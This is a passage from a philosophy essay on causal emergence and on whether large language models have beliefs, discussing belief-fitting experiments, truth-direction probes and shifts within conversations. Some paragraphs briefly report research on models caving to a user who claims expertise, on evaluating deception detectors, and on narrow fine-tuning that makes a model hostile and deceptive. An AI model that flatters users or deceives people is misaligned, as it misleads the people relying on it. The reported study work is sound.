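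He compares it to sending messages over a noisy line. If there are eight symbols and the receiver can't tell seven of them apart, the sender does better to treat those seven as one signal and use it half the time. Engineers have known since Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s that choosing symbols well can get more information through the same line.

Not every grouping raises effective information (EI). The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) describes a network in which one grouping raises EI from 1.15 bits to 1.55 and another lowers it to 0.18. Grouping can also raise EI in a deterministic system. In Hoel's example of six logic gates, each state has exactly one successor, but many states share the same successor. Grouping raises EI from 2.43 bits to 3 because it merges states that lead to the same result.

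### Where the extra information comes from

The rise from 0.54 bits to 1 is less impressive once we look at what the experimenter does. With the eight-state description, she sets the eighth state one time in eight. With the two-state description, she sets it half the time. She has changed her experiment as well as her description. If we keep the experiment the same, the two descriptions score equally:

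| How often she sets the eighth state | Eight-state description | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| One time in eight | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

(In every case, she divides the remaining trials equally among the other seven states.)

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the general objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He holds that the probability of each coarse state should be the sum of the probabilities of the detailed states it contains. A theorem called the data processing inequality then guarantees that grouping the states can never increase the information.

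Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replies that this would make nonsense of ordinary causal models, since nobody who tests a light switch weights "up" and "down" by how many atoms are involved. That seems right, and it is a good reason to flip the switch up and down equally often when testing it. But an atom-by-atom description of the same flips would contain just as much information. Grouping the atomic states into "up" and "down" is useful for choosing which trials to run, but it doesn't add information about what causes what.

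Grouping also discards information. In another of Hoel's examples, the first seven states have different effects, and one of them can never lead directly to the sixth or seventh state. Treating all seven as one state still raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object in *Causal Emergence* that interventions on such groups are ambiguous. For example, if two kinds of cholesterol affect the heart in opposite ways, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind is raised. Hoel averages equally over the members of a group, but they need not be equally common in nature. Eberhardt and Lee also show that dropping a variable and then grouping states can give a different result from grouping first.

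A higher score therefore isn't enough. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) adds that a usable grouping must reproduce the system's behaviour at the coarse level, as "on" and "off" do for the staircase lamp. The group of seven also passes this test, because knowing which of the seven states the system is in wouldn't help predict whether it will leave the group.

Dewhurst accepts that EI measures something worth knowing, but denies that it shows any new causal power. When we move from eight states to two, he says, "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". He thinks the coarse states are real patterns, in the sense that Ladyman and Ross adopted from Dennett, and that their emergence consists in what they let people explain and predict. If Kim's opponents hoped for mental powers that the physical ones don't already provide, this is much less than they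 wanted.

### Hoel's revision

Hoel's 2025 version answers some of this. He starts from two features that many measures of causation share. A cause is *sufficient* to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs, and *necessary* to the extent that the effect doesn't follow when the cause is absent. His score combines system-wide versions of the two, and equals the information divided by the most that a description with that many states could carry. The eight-state description scores 0.54/3, or 0.18, and the two-state description scores 1.

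The new score detects emergence that the old one, EI, does not. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within its current group. Grouping the states leaves EI at 1 bit but raises the new score from 1/3 to 1.

Hoel still recommends setting all the states equally often, but he no longer needs this to find a gain. Suppose the experimenter in the original example sets the eighth state one time in eight under both descriptions. Each description then carries 0.54 bits, but the score rises from 0.18 to 0.54 because we divide by 3 bits for the eight-state description and by 1 bit for the two-state one. The gain therefore no longer depends on a convenient choice of interventions, which was the complaint. It comes from rewarding a description for leaving out states that carry no information, and Dewhurst's objection also applies to that.

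The revision also changes Hoel's answer to Kim. In the earlier theory, only the scale with the highest EI was causally relevant, so a coarse description could exclude the detailed one altogether, which Hoel now finds counterintuitive. He now adds up the contributions of different scales. He starts from the most detailed description, groups states step by step, and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score. In the eight-state system, the individual states get 0.18 and the coarser scales share the remaining 0.82. On this view, no scale excludes another, because each is credited only with what it adds. But this follows from Hoel's definition of each share as the gain over the previous step. Kim could accept all the arithmetic and still say that the individual states produce every transition.

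Hoel acknowledges that his method requires choosing one route through the possible groupings, and that a large system has far too many groupings to search. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. He now discards groupings that don't reproduce the system's behaviour, which answers part of Eberhardt and Lee's objection.

More fundamentally, there is no causal emergence if every detailed state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor. Isolated systems behave this way under classical mechanics. Hoel replies that scientists' models are almost never so complete, and that talk of causes would be meaningless in a model of the entire universe because nobody would be outside it to intervene. This is a reasonable defence of using coarse causes in science, but it implies that the gain may depend on what a model leaves out.

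### From coarse causes to content

Neither the group of seven states nor the redness of a target is about anything. If the arguments in this debate succeed, they show that a property can make a difference to what happens even though a more detailed property is sufficient for it, but they don't show that belief is such a property.

To show that beliefs cause something their parts do not, someone would have to find that grouping people by their beliefs predicts their actions better than other groupings at a similar level of detail. Bennett's unity condition requires this kind of evidence, and the example of the woman seems to provide it. Whether she sees the brick, hears a shout or notices a shadow, she might duck, step aside or, if holding a baby, turn her back.

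Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, distinguishes a threat to mental causes "from below", which comes from neural detail, from another "from within", which concerns content. What a state is about depends partly on its relations to things outside the head, but muscles respond only to what reaches them from inside. Given the state's internal form, its content seems to make no further difference. Proportionality appears to make this worse, because relations to the outside world look like the unneeded detail that a proportional cause should leave out. Yablo answers that applying proportionality this strictly would rule out all causal relations.

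A vending machine accepts a banknote because of the note's size, ink and markings. A perfect forgery would work equally well, so being genuine makes no difference to what happens in the slot. But the manufacturer built the machine to respond to those markings because genuine notes have them. Similarly, the woman's brain may connect an internal state to ducking because, in the past, that state occurred when things were about to hit her or her ancestors. The state's relation to approaching objects would then help explain why it makes her duck, as Shea's account of content suggests, even if that relation has no additional effect when she ducks.

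The chess program passes some of these tests. Its programmer could change the code in any of several ways to stop the scoring routine from overrating attacks, and the program would then stop bringing its queen out early. Overrating attacks is therefore a good candidate for a cause of its play, and a better one than any particular line of code. The supposed opinion about the queen is a worse candidate, because in this version the only things to change under that name are the early queen moves themselves. But removing the overrating would change the program's moves in the same way whether the designer or the spectator is right about what it is.

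## Language models as a test of the criteria

The designer and the spectator disagreed about a small program. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise the same dispute on a much larger scale. Anyone with such a model's program and stored numbers could, given enough time, write out every step of its computation without using the word "belief". Yet people constantly predict what these systems will do from what they seem to believe. For example, a user who mentions that a patient has diabetes expects the model to take this into account when she later asks about his kidneys. Researchers can also change a single number inside a model and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain.

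Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how a model continues the text "New Orleans is in":

1. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. These lists pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then changes each token's list separately.
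3. From the final list for the last token, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one.
4. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Engineers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, then train it further on people's ratings of its answers.

### The next-token objection

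In 2022 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". This is the argument from omission applied to language models. But a model could have knowledge even if a description of it as predicting tokens leaves that out, just as a chess program compares moves even though all it does at a fundamental level is switch voltages.

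Herrmann and Levinstein think the objection confuses what engineers train a system to do with how the system does it. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people came to track the truth about some things because doing so served that end. A model might likewise keep track of which statements are true because this helps it predict text. Frankish (2024) adds in *What are large language models doing* that neural mechanisms of some sort produce our own utterances too.

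These replies answer an objection but don't show that any model has beliefs. A better point, close to Shanahan's, is that people write down mistakes, lies and stories as well as facts, so a system that predicts text well must often continue it with something false. Even if a model tracks the truth, then, we can't simply assume it believes what it writes.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether ascribing beliefs to language models helps to predict what they will do. They gave nine models three kinds of problem:

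- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The model gets facts from an American health survey, such as the patient's age, weight and medical history.
- Is this player a werewolf? In the game of Werewolf, some players have secret roles as werewolves, and the others try to identify them by talking. The model gets whatever one of the other players could have seen so far.
- Did people in one condition of a social-science experiment give a higher average response than people in another?

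Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases of each kind, with 16 prompts for each case. Three prompts are questions about how likely something is, to be answered with a number, a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice between five ranges. The other 13 call for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 of these form matching sets of three. In one set, the first prompt is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. In the second, missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person. The third is a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't. Anyone who cares only about the average result should switch from no to yes at 20 per cent in all three, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

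Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single number for each case, z, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they use the equation

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model says yes, and α and β are two numbers that they estimate separately for each prompt. Together, α and β fix the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β fixes how sharply it switches. If it switches at 0.2 and β is 2, for example, it will say yes about 75 per cent of the time when z is 0.3 and 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1.

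They estimate α and β from one group of cases and make predictions about another. For each new case, they either work out z from the three answers about likelihood and use it to predict the 13 decisions, or work out z from the decisions and use it to predict the three answers.

For the most capable models, these predictions put about 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They account for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). Both measures are much lower for weaker models. Allowing two numbers for each case, or a more flexible curve than the equation above, makes no detectable difference.

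Smolin and Wilder could also predict the best models' behavior in situations they had left out when fitting the equation. For example, they could predict a model's bets after fitting the equation only to the thresholds and costs, or its answers about kidneys after fitting it to answers about werewolves and experiments.

Asking one of the best models for a probability gives over 90 per cent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder get from using all its other answers. Weaker models are less consistent, often needing a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have degrees of belief that are not probabilities.

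### Why call the number a belief?

A single number can encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it are complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder restrict the rules. The chance of a yes must rise with z, which means β is positive. The model's stated probability must equal z on average. The 16 answers must be independent of one another once z is fixed. Smolin and Wilder also check whether the decisions carry information about the truth that z does not contain, and for capable models they find very little.

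The data don't require all of these restrictions. Suppose we replace every z with 1 − z, reverse the sign of every β, and let the stated probability equal 1 − z on average. The equations fit exactly as well as before, but they now describe a model that believes the opposite of what it says and always acts against its beliefs. This is the reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann found for preferences. Smolin and Wilder exclude it because they wouldn't call such a state a belief, which is as reasonable here as it was for desires. Many of their prompts also specify what the model should aim for, which removes some of the uncertainty about what it wants.

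A simple risk calculator is a greater difficulty. A program could work out a patient's risk from his age, weight and medical history, then apply one fixed rule for each of the 16 prompts. One number would predict its answers perfectly. So the experiment shows that capable models don't just respond to each form of words separately, but it doesn't distinguish a system with beliefs from a calculator. The same models also deal with werewolves and survey experiments, and rules fitted to some problems work for others, which counts against the comparison.

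The prompts also vary how the model has to decide more than they vary what the belief is relevant to. By Bennett's unity condition, a model with a high z would give better evidence of belief if it also warned the patient about painkillers that strain the kidneys, or expected his doctor to be worried. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that they tested only single decisions about yes-or-no matters. They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

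### Beliefs and quasi-beliefs

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman would disagree with that sceptic if the predictions are good enough. Smolin and Wilder cite Goldstein and Lederman's 2025 version of interpretationism, on which it is correct to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by doing so and assuming it is rational. On this view, the experiment is close to a direct test of belief, although someone still has to decide how accurate the predictions must be.

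An earlier paper, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024), considers the view that language models only pass on what people have written, as photocopiers do. That view makes it hard to explain how a model can introduce a new name for a new thing, which a model with beliefs and intentions could do. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can ascribe beliefs to very simple creatures without implying anything about consciousness. An interpretationist could therefore ascribe one or two beliefs to the risk calculator, as McCarthy did to his thermostat.

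The philosopher David Chalmers is more cautious. In 2025 he proposed saying that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he holds that language models give rise to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. This leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have real beliefs and desires, starting from how well ascribing these states explains what the models do. They also answer the objections that a model has no body and feels no pleasure.

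These philosophers could all accept all of Smolin and Wilder's data, but they disagree about whether belief requires anything more than the behaviour. Chalmers's term "quasi" is useful for reporting what the experiment found, but it leaves open whether the models really believe anything. Goldstein and Lederman think the behaviour settles that question, so they don't need the "quasi".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the opposite view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, a model that outputs "0.7" hasn't stated a probability. But its outputs would still predict one another, so Smolin and Wilder would still have found a pattern. The dispute would be about whether it is a pattern of belief.

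### Looking for belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers should look inside the model, because its behaviour consists only of text, while its internal states can be fully inspected. Researchers do this with a probe, which in its simplest form is a formula that multiplies each number in one of the model's internal lists by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies a statement as true if the total is high enough. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, and researchers call this a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

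A probe resembles the formula for temperature, which also calculates something from a list that never mentions it. But physicists can explain why their formula gives the temperature, whereas researchers find a probe's weights by fitting them to examples. They may have found something that merely goes along with truth in those examples. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

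- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, and gives the same verdict when someone rephrases a statement.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text. If researchers alter the state that marks "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, the model should give worse advice about going out in the rain.

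Accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a language model's representation is a belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe that was right about more than 80 per cent of a set of common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added statements containing "not". Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true.

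Uniformity is different because Herrmann and Levinstein say they require it partly for its usefulness to researchers. A model could represent truth in one way for claims about cities and in another for arithmetic. Its beliefs would then be harder to find, but that is no reason to think it has none.

Recent experiments suggest that uniformity and use do not always occur together. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and tested definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional truths (an example of the last is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor). A probe they trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But it scored only about 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5, at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

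When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the data together, it worked well on all of it, so a general truth direction does exist. Pushing the model's internal states along narrower directions made it more confident of correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though researchers can read it. If so, the representation that best meets the condition of uniformity fails the condition of use.

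*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall a fact, and fail when it has to work something out and store intermediate results. The directions also depend on which layer researchers examine and on whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness. These results are evidence against a single simple formula for belief, but weaker evidence against belief itself, since clocks are real and have no such formula either.

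### When the conversation changes the answer

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a truth direction can reverse during a conversation. They used yes-or-no questions to find a direction for factual answers in Google's Gemma 3. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, false answers moved to the factual side. The direction may only ever have marked the answer that the situation called for, so they looked for another that stayed the same on opposite day, and found one.

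They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one it discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new direction still worked for basic science questions, and the model answered 95 per cent of them correctly, down from 99 per cent. But for questions about the topic of the conversation, false answers now lay on the factual side. The model answered 78 per cent of the chakra questions correctly before that conversation and none afterwards.

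A real change of mind about one topic could look much like this. But Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, also used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect. The researchers conclude that the model is playing whatever part the conversation gives it, and that its beliefs haven't fundamentally changed.

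The same uncertainty affects attempts to detect lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it. It is then unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is playing a deceiver as instructed. A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe, so a statement that contradicts what it says elsewhere may be honest. Smith and colleagues recommend trying many closely related scenarios to see which explanation fits them, but say there may be no fact of the matter for current models.

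After the show, we can ask Toon's actor, who plays the inspector, what he really thinks. If we ask a language model, the question is just another prompt, and the answer may belong to another role. Lampinen and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out for their own questions.

### The model, the conversation or the character

If a model seems to believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, we can avoid a contradiction by saying that the two beliefs belong to different things. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare these candidates:

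- the model, meaning the design and the stored numbers that all its conversations share
- the hardware that runs it
- the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware
- the thread, which is the conversation itself, even if the company switches to another model halfway through
- a persona, which is a stable character with its own beliefs, values and traits.

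Chalmers chooses the thread over the model and the hardware. He rejects the model because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations. The hardware is also unsuitable because one conversation can move from a server in New York to another in Texas, and one chip can handle many conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a better choice, because attention carries internal states from one token to the next. Researchers asked Claude, a model made by Anthropic, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If Anthropic had switched to another model after the words "His hunger", the new model would have had to read the text again and form its own plan,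 and it might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation would contain two minds, one after the other.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is a lasting subject behind even one model's part in a conversation, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that when Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the 101st token, it draws on the previous hundred through 64,000 separate channels. That number shows only that a lot of information passes between steps. The rabbit example is a better answer to Birch, because the plan wasn't yet in the transcript when it began to influence the line.

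Smolin and Wilder's method can measure how much a model's answers depend on the model and how much on the conversation. They had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which passage came before. Answers that followed one passage still helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well than answers that followed the same passage. This evidence suggests that training gives a model similar beliefs across conversations, and that the reasoning in each conversation then changes them.

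Personas could explain the sudden reversals. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it hostile and deceptive on unrelated topics, as if it had taken on an evil character. Beckmann and Butlin also describe an experiment on an internal direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. When the model plays its usual helpful assistant, the direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a fraudulent email, but it responds strongly to the fraudulent email when the model plays the evil persona. If beliefs work like this too, we could say that each persona has consistent beliefs even though the model as a whole does not. This wouldn't help with a part that the model plays only once, because Beckmann and Butlin count something as a persona only if it is stable enough to recognise again.

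### Three conclusions from the same data

An interpretationist can conclude that the most capable models have degrees of belief about patients, werewolves and experiments, and that weaker models have them to a lesser extent. This conclusion doesn't depend on finding a truth direction, so the failures of truth directions don't count against it. She must specify what she is interpreting, and a persona or a single conversation will be easier to interpret than a whole model. If treating a model as sincere and treating it as playing a part predict its behavior equally well, she may have to accept that nothing determines which is right, as Dennett did with Ella.

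An inner-state realist will want to know what in the network corresponds to z, since Smolin and Wilder inferred z entirely from text. They leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and suggest that behavioural work like theirs can tell researchers what to look for. The realist already has some evidence of a state like an intention, since the "rabbit" state represents an outcome and helps to bring it about. The evidence for belief is weaker. The truth directions found so far cover only some subjects, except for a general one, which may not influence what the model says. The realist should therefore suspend judgement about whether a model believes that the patient is ill.

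An eliminativist can point out that the network contains many overlapping truth directions, that some of them reverse when the speaker changes, and that nobody agrees on who the believer is. None of this looks much like the ordinary idea of belief. Churchland once imagined sentences as one-dimensional shadows of solid figures in the brain, and an eliminativist could say that z is such a shadow of a state with thousands of dimensions. A second number added nothing, which is unsurprising because all the prompts about a case concerned the same yes-or-no question.

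Herrmann and Levinstein predict that if no representation meets their conditions, describing models as having beliefs probably won't be very useful. Researchers could test this on a model whose answers Smolin and Wilder's method predicts well. They would look for an internal state that rises and falls with z, change it, and see whether all 13 decisions shift together. If the decisions did shift together, the eliminativist would have to explain why that state shouldn't count as a belief. If each decision depended on a different state, the realist would have good reason to deny that the model has a belief about the patient, but the interpretationist could still ascribe one.
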